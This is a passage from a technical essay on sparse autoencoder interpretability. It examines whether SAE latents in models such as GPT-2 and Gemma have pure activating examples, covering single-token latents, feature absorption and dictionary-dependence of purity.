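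SAE latents also have this problem, though they might be expected to have it less than neurons or random directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes a latent that seems to track the topic of a text. A language model given five activating examples from the same text explained the latent as references to violence, death or controversial events. Given five examples from different texts, it explained the latent as a specific, named concept within some broader category, which is vague enough to fit almost anything.

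van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested SAE latents from two language models on four collections of text. The explanations stayed similar from one collection to another, so they didn't reproduce the BERT result. What changed was how well the explanations predicted the latents' coefficients. The ten latents with the best scores on one collection of general web text overlapped with the ten best on another less than a random choice would. The metric that van der Ben and colleagues call purity is another measure of selectivity.

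Drawing top examples from several sources helps recover a feature's direction, even though each example remains a mixture. Suppose that ten examples each have coefficient 10 for the target feature and 8 for a companion feature, and that all the feature directions are at right angles. If every example has a different companion, the average of the ten activations is only 14 degrees from the target direction, compared with 39 degrees for a single example. If they all have the same companion, as examples from one source easily might, averaging doesn't help.

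### Ranking by purity instead of strength

With a dictionary, researchers could rank inputs by purity score, which would put input B first. They would still need a minimum coefficient, because an example with a small coefficient is mostly error. An error of length 1 at a right angle to the target tilts the recovered direction by 14 degrees when the coefficient is 4, and by 84 degrees when it is 0.1.

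This kind of ranking excludes inputs with large companions and leaves only ordinary data that the network could receive in use. But it can't remove a companion that is always present. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together, so an SAE may give them a single latent, and the mixture would then get a perfect score.

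The score also omits whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. If the figure for one activation is exactly 65 percent, and the reconstruction and the remainder are at right angles, their lengths are 0.81 and 0.59 of the activation's length. If only one latent were active, counting the remainder as another contribution would lower its score from 1 to 0.58. A ranking by purity should therefore include the remainder in the denominator, or at least exclude inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly.

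### Cropping images and shortening texts

Another approach is to change the input. Some concept-extraction methods for image networks cut photographs into pieces, enlarge each piece to the network's usual input size, and compute a new activation for it. A crop of a dog's ear no longer contains the grass or the owner, so their features should disappear. Cropping can't separate the ear's colour, texture and shape, because they occupy the same pixels. Enlargement may also add blur. Many image networks train on random crops, so large crops resemble their training data, but tiny, heavily enlarged ones do not.

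Selecting one patch's activation from the whole image doesn't have the same effect. Chiaburu and colleagues train their SAEs on patch activations from image transformers, in which patches exchange information, so the activation for a patch of a dog's ear can still contain features of the grass around the dog. Cropping the image before running the network prevents this, but also removes context the network may need to recognise the ear.

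For text, the equivalent is to delete words from the beginning while the latent's coefficient stays high. This can remove features for the topic or for earlier sentences, but not those for the final word's spelling or part of speech. The remaining text may still be a natural phrase, although a fragment that begins mid-sentence is less typical. If only the last token remains, it becomes the first token, where many models produce extreme activations.

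A shorter text doesn't always activate fewer features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares prompts that contain a noun with prompts that add an adjective, and finds latents that are active on the noun alone but not on the combination, so deleting the adjective would reactivate them. The DNA latent is a clearer exception. It is sometimes inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence and becomes the only active latent towards the end, so cutting the sequence short would remove the pure example.

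### Synthetic inputs

Researchers can also create inputs for a latent, for instance by having a language model write text that matches the latent's explanation. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two such texts that activated their latents more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, so the strongest possible input may be missing from the corpus. The generated text can look natural, but nothing in the method makes it more likely to activate only one feature. One of the two latents, for example, responds to code in the programming language Dart, and a text full of Dart code presumably also activates features for programming in general.

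Text that resembles a latent's activating examples may also fail to activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight latents with high interpretability scores that never fired on text generated to resemble their activating examples. Three of them may have failed to fire because the passages opened with the words meant to trigger the latent, with no context before them.

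A more direct method is to optimise the input itself. For an image, this means adjusting the pixels step by step to raise one latent's coefficient, and an extra penalty could discourage all the others:

maximize zᵢ − λ × (sum of zⱼ over every j other than i)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the directions have length one, a high value favours inputs that are both strong and pure. This could remove any companion that the dictionary contains and that the target doesn't require. But the result may look nothing like a photograph, and the SAE has learned to decompose only the activations that ordinary images produce. If it reports a single active latent on a strange pattern of pixels, the network may be using features that the SAE never learned to recognise. Keeping the optimised image close to real ones reduces this risk, but also restores some of the companions that real images contain.

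Researchers could skip the input and set the activation directly to b + zᵢwᵢ, which is exactly pure. But they must already know wᵢ to do this, so it can't help them discover wᵢ. The activation also may not resemble any that the network computes, and GPT-2 responded differently to artificial activations built from SAE latents than to real ones.

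## Do latents that respond to one token supply pure examples?

The strongest examples of most latents are mixtures, because a passage of text has many properties at once. A single token has fewer, so latents that respond to only one token are better candidates for pure examples. They are the best candidates at the very start of a network, where an activation can contain nothing but the token.

### The embedding layer

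A language model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary item. GPT-2 then adds a second vector for the token's position. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models instead encode position later, inside attention, the step that moves information between tokens. Their starting activations are therefore rows of the table, apart from a fixed scaling factor.

If we count each row of the embedding table as a feature, every activation contains exactly one feature, so every input is a pure example and separability holds for every token that occurs in the data. Superposition doesn't prevent this, although Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 tokens and only 2,560 dimensions. We also don't need to search for the features, because the table is part of the model's weights.

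Any finite dataset becomes separable if we count each distinct activation as its own feature. Doing this for token embeddings is better justified, because the network stores those vectors one by one, but a dictionary with one feature per token leaves out everything that tokens share. The blog version of *Tokenized SAEs* reports that closely related tokens in GPT-2, such as "cat" and "Cat", usually have a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, with all the parts at right angles to one another. At a similarity of 0.8, the shared part has 0.89 of the vector's length and the token's own part has 0.45, so their purity scores are 0.67 and 0.33. At a similarity of 0.5, both scores are 0.5.

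Broader categories can be read from the embedding too. Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims*, tested 175 categories, such as animals, emotions and professions, on Gemma 3 4B. For 153 of them, the sign of a single entry of the embedding separated members from the rest of the vocabulary fairly well. If the network uses such categories as features, the embedding of "cat" is already a mixture of features.

GPT-2 also adds a position vector to the activation, so a token feature there can be pure only once that vector is subtracted. Subtracting it is easy because the position vectors are also in the weights.

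The effect of attention is harder to undo, because after the network's first block an activation can contain information from any earlier token. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) compared the final activations of about 38,000 prompts with the activations that single vocabulary items produce without context. In every model and layer they tested, more than 20 percent of the prompt activations were closest to the context-free activation of their own final token or a near-identical one, which is far above chance with more than 50,000 tokens to choose from. The token remains a large part of the activation, but in many prompts the context had moved the activation closer to that of a different token.

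### Counting single-token latents

The largest study of these latents is *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* by Cho, Wu and colleagues. It covers 3.9 million latents from published SAEs for six models. (A workshop version, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, covered 3.5 million latents in five models.) For each latent, the researchers took the 20 strongest activations and applied three tests. The lexical purity must be at least 0.6, so at least 12 of the 20 fall on one token or its variants. The token must be a complete word. The third test uses the gap ratio,

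gap ratio = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

where v₁ and v₂ are the two largest values. It must be at least 0.3, so a latent whose highest value is 10 needs a runner-up of 7 or less.

In GPT-2 small, 364 latents pass, and 331 of them, or 91 percent, are in layer 0. Cho and colleagues give the prevalence as 1.48 percent for GPT-2 small, 0.47 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 0.14 percent for Gemma 2 9B. Each percentage is the number found in all layers divided by the number of latents in one layer. The 364 latents are 0.12 percent of all 294,912 latents in GPT-2 small.

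The tests exclude many latents that are relevant here. A word fragment would serve as well as a whole word for a pure example, and 4,227 GPT-2 latents pass without the complete-word rule. The gap rule is odder because it can exclude a latent for responding consistently to one word. The latent for "follow" has a lexical purity of 1.00 and a gap ratio of 0.40, so its runner-up must also be a form of "follow". A latent that responded equally strongly to every "follow" would therefore have a gap ratio near zero and fail.

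This may be why Cho and colleagues find only one single-token latent among the 24,576 in an SAE for GPT-2's layer 8. Dooms and Wilhelm inspected the first 21 latents of the same SAE by hand and labelled nine as responding to one token, including "told", "example" and "recipe". Using a looser criterion, they estimate that 35 to 45 percent of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

Some latents that pass the tests also aren't very selective. The latent for "Parks" has a lexical purity of 0.64, and its strongest activations include "parking" and "Recreation".

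Even 4,227 latents would cover at most 8 percent of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The missing tokens are mostly rare, which is a serious gap for separability. In layer 0, two thirds of the single-token latents respond to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, and only 28 percent respond to rarer ones, which make up about 80 percent of the vocabulary.

### "Layer 0" means different things

The 91 percent figure is easier to interpret once we know where each SAE reads the network. According to Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page, the GPT-2 SAE reads the input to the first block, before any attention, so the activation is exactly one token vector plus one position vector. The other SAEs read the network later. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, and He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, placed their layer 0 SAEs after the first block, which includes a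 round of attention.

So Gemma's layer 0 corresponds to GPT-2's layer 1, where the count has fallen from 331 to 17. Cho and colleagues suggest that layer 0 encodes token identity before attention mixes in information from other positions. That fits GPT-2 well, but it can't explain the change between Gemma's layers 0 and 1, because both come after attention.

The counts also depend on the detection method. In experiments comparing SAE families, Cho and colleagues used a second method that does not involve activations. They compared each latent's direction with every token's embedding and selected latents that matched one token much better than any other. The table gives both counts. The third-column counts for Gemma and Llama are inferred from the published percentages and ratios.

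| Model | Position of the layer 0 SAE | Found from activations | Found from directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Before the first block | 364 | 220 (layer 0 only) |
| Gemma 2 2B | After the first block | about 77 | 2,626 |
| Gemma 2 9B | After the first block | about 23 | 3,759 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | After the first block | about 1 | 2,872 |

The paper reports that single-token latents are 46 times as prevalent in Gemma 2 9B as in Llama 3.1 8B. Counts of 23 latents in Gemma and one in Llama would give that ratio, after allowing for Llama's wider SAEs. With the second method, the ratio is about 2. The decline from Gemma 2 2B to 9B is also much smaller with this method, from 0.62 to 0.55 percent of all latents. However, the second method covers only the top 1 percent of latents in each layer, so it could not have shown a very large difference.

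Much of the 46-fold gap probably comes from the last step in making the Llama SAEs. He et al. trained them to keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients, then replaced that rule with a threshold. According to Cho et al., this conversion changes the distribution of activations, which is why the first method finds almost nothing.

### Selective latents, mixed inputs

On average, 92 percent of a single-token latent's activation mass falls on its top token, compared with 34 percent for other latents. Cho and colleagues point out that this is expected, because the gap ratio selects for it. The percentage also doesn't show that these latents have pure examples, because it measures selectivity, and other latents could still fire on the same token.

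Single-token latents almost never fire together. Of the positions where at least one of a pair fires, both fire at less than 0.1 percent. This is nearly automatic, because each position holds only one token. But a single-token latent can still fire alongside latents for grammar, topic or position. If every token had its own latent, one of these latents would fire at every position, so no other kind of latent could ever fire alone.

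The directions of these latents have an average cosine similarity of 0.67 with the embedding of their top token, compared with 0.39 for other latents. This is good evidence that they represent tokens, but 0.67 corresponds to an angle of 48 degrees. In GPT-2's layer 0, where the activation is the embedding plus a position vector, a latent at that angle can account for only about 45 percent of the embedding's squared length, so something else must supply the rest. If one other latent at a right angle to the first supplied it, the purity score would be about 0.47, and if several did, the score would be lower. The constant b could also supply part of it, which would raise the score.

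The study's main experiment removes a latent's contribution wherever it is active and measures how the model's score for the latent's token changes. It covers 208 combinations of model, layer and SAE family. In 178 of them, the score fell significantly more than when the researchers removed other latents of similar strength. So the latents affect the model's predictions, at least for their own tokens. This doesn't show that the activations are pure examples, because removing one feature from an activation that contains several would also have an effect.

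A follow-up test gives better evidence about purity. Cho and colleagues removed a latent, converted the remaining activation directly into token scores, and checked whether the token's rank had at most doubled. If the input were pure, only b and the error would remain, and the token should usually become hard to identify. The token's rank at most doubled for 27 percent of latents in GPT-2's layer 0, 62 to 71 percent in the two Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope SAEs, and 96 to 98 percent in the two models with Llama Scope SAEs.

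A high rate suggests that other latents on the same input also represent the token. It could also mean that the token already ranked low, since a fall from 10,000th to 20,000th place would count as keeping its rank. The low rate in GPT-2's layer 0 fits the idea that activations are closest to pure before attention.

The role of a latent also depends on the SAE family. In Gemma 2 2B, researchers matched latents from two families by token and compared how many later layers were disrupted when each latent was removed. The counts were similar for 93 percent of code and mathematics tokens, but for only 29 percent of function words. Removing the latent for "al" (as in "et al.") in layer 22 lowered the token's score by 0.38 with one family and 2.72 with the other. The workshop version contrasted SAEs by training objective. When the researchers later changed only the activation function, the causal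 difference reversed, so they now suspect that other parts of the training recipe explain the difference between the families.

### The missing measurement

None of these results includes the purity scores of the inputs on which single-token latents fire. Those scores would be easy to compute for published SAEs, since GPT-2, for example, has only 364 such latents. For each one, a researcher would record every coefficient at the positions where the latent is active, calculate the scores, and report the highest and the average.

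The nearest published figure covers all tokens. Bloom (2024) reports in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that an average of 12 latents are active per token in layer 0, rising to 71 in layer 9. Cho and colleagues used the same SAEs. The layer 0 activation is the sum of exactly two vectors, but the SAE uses about 12 latents on average to reconstruct it.

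The SAE has 24,576 latents for 50,257 tokens, and a fifth of the latents never fire, so most tokens have to share latents. Dooms and Wilhelm found that each common token activates a small group of latents, that more common tokens activate fewer, and that tokens with similar meanings share latents. Very common tokens may come close to having a latent to themselves. This might be true of more tokens in a wider SAE, since Dooms and Wilhelm also found that each latent in a wider SAE responds to fewer tokens.

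### Giving every token its own vector

Dooms and Wilhelm built this arrangement directly into an SAE. Their tokenized SAE has a lookup table with a learned vector for every vocabulary item, and it adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction:

reconstruction = b + lookup(t) + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zᵣwᵣ

where t is the current token. The other latents no longer have to represent the token, and most of them stop doing so. In GPT-2's layer 8, 76 percent of the latents in Bloom's SAE respond to some token presented without context. In the tokenized SAEs, fewer than 5 percent respond strongly to any single token. They also need about 25 percent fewer active latents for the same quality of reconstruction.

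Every activation now contains exactly one lookup vector, so the remaining latents can have pure examples only if that vector is disregarded. The token at each position is known, so a researcher can subtract its vector. Projecting out the whole lookup table would normally leave nothing, because its 50,257 token vectors would span all 768 dimensions. Subtracting one vector still leaves many latents active together. The tokenized SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm trained across GPT-2's layers use 30 latents per activation.

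Subtraction can also remove part of what researchers want to study. The discussion below the blog version describes earlier SAEs whose encoders could not use the token directions. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on each of the three words in the right context, but in those SAEs such latents tended not to fire. The feature for the bridge apparently overlaps with the vectors for its words.

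### Running one token at a time

The most direct way to make a pure example is to give the model a single token, so that attention has no other tokens to use. Nalagatla did this for every token in the vocabularies of four language models, which range from 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. It takes about 20 minutes per model on one GPU.

The resulting activations still contain much more than a token's identity. All 175 categories remained readable in all four models. A simple count of matching signs separated a category's members from other tokens with an average AUC between 0.975 and 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The categories also overlap. "Owl" is both a bird and an animal, so if the network has a feature for each, even this one-word input activates both.

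The network seems to use these categories. When Nalagatla reversed the signs of a category's entries while Qwen 3.5 4B generated text, the scores of that category's tokens fell by 10 to 14 points, far more than when the same number of random entries changed sign. But each of these features is a sign pattern across hundreds of entries, not a single direction, so the results don't translate directly into purity scores.

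A token on its own also occupies the first position, where many models produce extreme activations. For each token in 50 long texts, the post *Massive Activations and Why BOS Is Important in Tokenized SAE Unigrams* compared the activation in the text with the activation from an artificial prompt. Putting BOS, the marker that opens a text, before the token gave a much closer match than the token alone. Even BOS followed by a randomly chosen token gave a closer match than the right token alone. Nalagatla's method may avoid much of this problem because it uses only signs, so a few enormous entries count no more than any others. But only about 58 percent of the signs stay the same when the token appears in ordinary text, and about half would match by chance if positive and negative signs were equally common.

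Dooms and Wilhelm initialised their lookup table with the activations for the marker followed by each token, then trained it. According to the blog version, the learned vectors typically point about 24 degrees away from the activations they started from. They also identify the last token of a long prompt with 88 to 98 percent accuracy in the layers tested, compared with 35 to 77 percent for the original activations. So the activation of a token with no context isn't the best estimate of that token's direction. It presumably also contains features of the prompt itself, such as being near the start of a text.

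One-token prompts can't supply examples of features that need context. In the layer 8 SAE for GPT-2, 24 percent of latents don't respond to any token by itself. Dooms and Wilhelm also tried the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and a minority of latents, those with the more interesting meanings, responded to none of them.

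## Is purity a fact about the network or about the chosen dictionary?

The one-word input "owl" is a pure example if every token counts as a feature, but a mixture if birds and animals are separate features. The purity score of any input depends on the dictionary in the same way.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents shapes in three colours and three forms. A dictionary with one entry per colour and one per form has six entries and reconstructs a blue square as "blue" plus "square". If the two contributions have equal length, the purity score is 0.5. A dictionary with one entry per combination has nine entries and reconstructs the same activation from "blue square" alone, for a score of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly.

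The gap can be much wider. For activations with 768 entries, a dictionary that contains each neuron's axis in both directions has 1,536 directions and reconstructs every activation exactly. But nearly every neuron contributes to each activation, so if the contributions are similar in size, the score is about 1/768, or 0.001. Clustering is the opposite extreme. It assigns each activation to one group and represents it by that group's direction, so every activation has a score of 1 regardless of the network. Counting the reconstruction error as another contribution would lower the score when there are few groups and the fit is poor, but not when each distinct activation has its own group, because then there is no error.

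### Why a wide enough dictionary makes every activation pure

The usual training objective for an SAE favours something close to clustering when latents are plentiful. Dorrell shows this in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* for an idealised SAE, which uses the best possible coefficients instead of the ones an encoder computes. The loss for one activation is

|x − b − (z₁w₁ + … + zᵣwᵣ)|² + 2λ(z₁ + … + zᵣ)

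where every w has length one and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the sum of the coefficients, known as an L1 penalty. Suppose x − b equals 3w₁ + 4w₂, with w₁ and w₂ at right angles. The coefficients add up to 7, but x is only 5 away from b. A new entry that points straight from b to x would therefore need a coefficient of only 5. The reconstruction would be the same, and the penalty would fall from 14λ to 10λ.

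This works for any two entries with different directions, because the length of their sum is less than the sum of their lengths. So if the dictionary has room for more entries, any solution with two different entries active on one activation can be improved. In the best solution, each activation has at most one active entry, so every activation with an active entry is pure.

Dorrell also calculates that this takes one entry for each ray from b that contains an activation farther than λ from b. Activations on the same ray can share an entry. An activation at distance ℓ from b gets the coefficient z = ℓ − λ, which minimises (ℓ − z)² + 2λz, and an activation closer than λ gets no entry. The opposite pairs of dense latents are the one-dimensional case, where there are only two rays. The 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used might need nearly 8 billion entries.

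SAEs of practical size are far from this limit. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with the same penalty. The smallest, with 768 latents, averages 35 active ones, and the largest, with 98,304, averages 44. To see why the average didn't fall, they moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some carried information the smaller SAE lacked, such as a latent for the phrase "make sure", and adding these raised the number of active latents. Others were narrower versions or combinations of existing latents, and swapping these in lowered the number on average. Over this range, the two effects roughly cancelled.

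Dorrell's theory supports the same conclusion. Adding a latent can lower the loss whenever some activation's reconstruction error is longer than λ. For a published GPT-2 SAE with 24,576 latents, Dorrell estimates λ at about 2.3. The error's standard deviation along its largest direction alone is about 3, so the error must exceed λ on many tokens.

Wider dictionaries do contain more combinations, though. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. The second SAE used about four latents per direction. It split a direction for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with E, among others. An activation that looked like a pure example of "Einstein" in the wide dictionary would be a mixture in the narrow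 one. The decomposition explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so part of "Einstein" may not come from these broader concepts.

### How overlapping features become exclusive latents

An input can be pure in latents but mixed in features, most clearly when the features form a hierarchy. Suppose again that the dog feature is (1, 0) and the labrador feature is (0, 1), so a labrador's activation is (1, 1). With one latent per feature, the labrador's coefficients add up to 2 and its purity score is 0.5.

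An SAE can lower this sum in two ways. In feature splitting, it has a latent for each breed and none for dogs in general. In feature absorption, it keeps a latent that looks like a dog latent but doesn't fire on labradors. Either way, the labrador latent points along (1, 1), so it includes the dog feature. It is the only latent active on a labrador, with a coefficient of 1.41 and a purity score of 1. Dorrell regards absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "any other dog".

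*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves that absorption lowers the penalty, using a number δ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption. On a labrador, the dog latent has coefficient 1 − δ and the labrador latent has coefficient 1. The labrador latent's direction is the labrador feature plus δ times the dog feature. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the coefficients add up to 2 − δ. The proof slightly overstates the reduction in the penalty, because it lets the labrador latent's direction grow longer as δ increases. If directions must have length one, the sum is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

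They found the same thing in language models, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on most tokens that start with S, but on "short" a latent for that word fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a linear classifier uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But its coefficient is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the activation.

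Chanin and colleagues found this kind of absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect. The SAE in the "short" example averages 59 active latents, so "short" isn't close to pure even there. But absorption lowers the count of active latents by one even though the feature is still present in the activation.

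Pure examples don't always prevent absorption. In a simulation with four features at right angles, Chanin and colleagues let the child feature occur without its parent 5 percent of the time, which gives every feature some pure examples. The SAE still blended part of the parent into the child's latent. When both features were present with strength 1, the parent's latent had a coefficient of only 0.67.

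### Dorrell's stability condition

A dictionary with separate dog and labrador latents is unstable, meaning a small change can always lower the loss. The SAE can subtract a little from the dog latent's coefficient on every labrador and tilt the labrador latent's direction towards the dog feature to compensate. The subtraction never makes a coefficient negative, because the dog latent is active on every labrador. If some labradors had no dog feature, the subtraction would make their coefficients negative, and avoiding this would raise the loss by more than the change lowered it.

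Dorrell turns this into a condition that any locally optimal dictionary must satisfy. Let mⱼ be the average of latent j's coefficient over all the data, and let θₖⱼ be the angle between the directions of latents k and j. For each latent k, it must be possible to choose weights on the inputs where k is inactive, nonnegative and adding up to one, such that

weighted average of zⱼ/mⱼ = 1 − cos θₖⱼ for every other latent j.

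The condition requires the other latents to be active enough when k is inactive. If k is the dog latent and j is the labrador latent, zⱼ is zero on every input where k is inactive, so the left side is zero. The right side is zero only if the two directions are identical. Separate latents for dogs and labradors therefore fail the condition whatever the angle between them. Latents that never fire together easily meet it when they are at right angles and are sometimes all inactive at once, which is why splitting and absorption produce stable dictionaries.

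Leaving the labrador feature out of the dictionary doesn't help, because an optimal dictionary with a dog latent must then tilt that latent towards the labrador feature, even if the two features are at right angles. This follows from a related condition on the reconstruction error.

### What pure examples contribute

Pure examples are one way to satisfy the condition, and the sufficient condition for separable data mentioned earlier follows from this. Let aⱼ be feature j's coefficient at its pure example. If the data also include an input on which nothing is active, a dictionary with one latent per feature passes if, for every k,

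sum of (1 − cos θₖⱼ) mⱼ/aⱼ over every j other than k ≤ 1.

The proof puts a weight of (1 − cos θₖⱼ) mⱼ/aⱼ on the pure example of each feature j, and the remaining weight on the empty input. At the pure example of j, zⱼ equals aⱼ and every other feature is zero, so the weighted average of zⱼ/mⱼ is exactly 1 − cos θₖⱼ. The inequality ensures that the weights on the pure examples add up to at most one.

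Each feature's average strength must therefore be small compared with its strength when no other feature is active, and this is hard to satisfy in a language model. If each feature is about as strong alone as it usually is when active, mⱼ/aⱼ is the share of inputs on which feature j is active. If the directions are also at right angles, the sum equals L, the average number of other active features, so the inequality requires L to be at most 1. If L is about 40, as the counts from GPT-2's layer 8 suggest, a pure example would need to be about 40 times as strong as a typical occurrence of its feature.

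The inequality is sufficient but not necessary, because mixtures can satisfy the original condition too, often more efficiently. A pure example of feature j raises the weighted average for j only, while an input with ten active features raises ten averages. Suppose there are three features at right angles, each with strength 1 when active. No feature is active on 40 percent of inputs, and each of the three possible pairs is active on 20 percent. No input is pure, and each feature has an average of 0.4. A test of the first feature can put a weight of 0.4 on an input where the other two are active and 0.6 on an empty input. The weighted averages for those two features both come to 0.4 × 1/0.4 = 1, as the condition requires, and by symmetry the other features pass too.

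Passing doesn't guarantee that training will find the dictionary, either. The condition is necessary for a local optimum but not sufficient, and a local optimum may not be the best solution. In the simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the SAE learned a different dictionary even though the correct one seems to pass comfortably. The sum in the inequality is at most 0.35 if the four features had the same frequencies as in their main experiment (25, 5, 5 and 5 percent).

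### The test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on the 24,576-latent SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, its training corpus. The 3,700 latents active on more than 0.5 percent of tokens form about 14 million ordered pairs, and none of these pairs violated the condition. None of the larger sets Dorrell sampled, which had up to 100 latents, violated it either.

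Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE, unchanged, to other layers.

| GPT-2 layer | Pairs that violate the condition | Share of variance the SAE fails to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 146 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 22 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.38 |

All of these violations were strict hierarchies, in which one latent never fired without another. At layer 6, most of them involved a single latent that fires on all of the first 40 tokens of a text, so other latents that fire only early in a text never fire without it. At layer 8, this latent fires on only some of those tokens.

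English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. On French text, a latent that responds to foreign words in English text fired so widely that a latent for words like "as" never fired without it. But in the training corpus, one of the latents in these foreign-language violations fired 2,129 times, 2,115 of them without the foreign-word latent. The data therefore affect which latents count as separate parts, even when the network and the dictionary stay the same.

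The clean result on OpenWebText is good evidence that the SAE was well optimised for its training data, but almost no evidence of pure examples. For a pair of latents at right angles to pass, latent j only has to reach its average once while latent k is off. If j is active on 1 percent of tokens with a typical coefficient of 5, its average is 0.05, so one typical activation without k is enough, even if dozens of other latents are active on the same token. The test also checks latents rather than features, and SAE training tends to turn overlapping features into latents that pass.

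### Does the network privilege one dictionary?

A realist about features could accept all of this and still argue that some dictionaries are better than others because they match what the network computes. An input would then be pure if it activated only one entry in the best-matching dictionary, regardless of how many SAE features it activated.

A true dictionary can exist even if SAEs disagree about it and the best reconstruction doesn't reveal it. SAEs don't fully recover even the known dictionary used to generate SynthSAEBench's artificial activations. One design, the matching pursuit SAE, chooses latents one at a time to fit whatever the previous ones left over. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, this SAE's reconstructions improved, but its latents matched the true features less well.

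Giving positive evidence for a privileged dictionary is harder. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) borrows the philosophy of science's no-miracles argument, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the things it describes didn't exist. The paper acknowledges that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real. The argument also works only if the dictionary succeeds where a wrong one would fail, and the usual SAE evaluations may not show this. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of them.

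Interventions on the network are more informative. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" latent's contribution, the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped sharply. When they first took the initial-S direction out of that latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the network was using the initial-S component of "short", at least for this task, even though the SAE had merged it into the "short" latent. This supports counting initial S and "short" as separate features, but it doesn't show that either is indivisible.

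*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the weights of a small 67-million-parameter language model, rather than the activations, into simple components that add up to the original weights. On each input, the method marks a few components as necessary, and the others must be removable in any combination without changing the output much. When the number of available components varied eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict a block's output from its input, used more latents roughly in proportion to their size.

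The removal rule explains the difference. Suppose the method split one component into many specialised copies and marked only one as necessary on each input. The output would have to stay the same whether the unmarked copies were off or on, but switching them all on would make it too large and point it in the wrong direction. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, gives the related reason that extra copies would stop the components from adding up to the network's weights.

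This is the best evidence so far that a network can favour one level of detail, but a stable count could partly reflect the method's own rules. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that one must first accept that networks beyond toy models have such mechanisms. Their components are parts of the weights, so the result doesn't directly supply a dictionary for activations.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tests SAE latents against the model's weights by measuring how strongly each latent's direction engages attention. But if a wide SAE divides one direction among several latents, each gets a lower score and may miss the threshold, even though the network uses their sum. A latent with a low score could therefore be either an artefact or a fragment of a direction the network uses.

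*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that formal work on causality has not yet identified a standard set of units. Leask and colleagues, who are unsure whether one exists, recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. That is reasonable for steering a model or detecting a concept, but it gives no basis for calling an example pure in an absolute sense. If the realists are right, the "short" experiment suggests that pure examples are rarer than SAEs make them look, because the network used a feature that was hidden inside another SAE latent.

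## How pure must examples be, and what have searches for extreme points found?

Even if everyone agreed on a dictionary, the best inputs for many features would probably be nearly pure at most. Whether they would be good enough depends on how much impurity the recovery method tolerates. A theorem partly establishes this tolerance for successive projection.

### The guarantee for successive projection

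Let W be the matrix whose r columns are the features. Each data point is a mixture of these columns, with nonnegative coefficients that add up to at most one, plus an error. Gillis and Vavasis prove that if the errors are small enough, the algorithm selects a point close to each feature. Apart from constant factors, the condition is

ε ≤ σ³ / (√r K²)

and the result is

distance from a selected point to its feature ≤ ε K² / σ²

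Here ε is the length of the largest error in any data point, and K is the length of the longest feature. The smallest singular value of W, σ, is the length of the shortest vector we can make by combining the features with weights whose squares add up to one. It equals 1 when the features have length one and are at right angles to one another, and it approaches 0 as one feature gets close to a combination of the others.

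A nearly pure example differs from its feature by an error that includes the contributions of other features. We can call the length of this error the example's contamination. Because ε is a maximum, the feature whose purest example has the most contamination determines ε for the whole dataset.

When features overlap more, examples must be purer and the result can be less accurate. If σ halves, the tolerated contamination falls to an eighth and the error can be four times as large. Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, prove that this growth in error can't be reduced in general when there are three or more features. They construct datasets where the error grows this fast at the second selected point.

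### What the guarantee requires of 768 features

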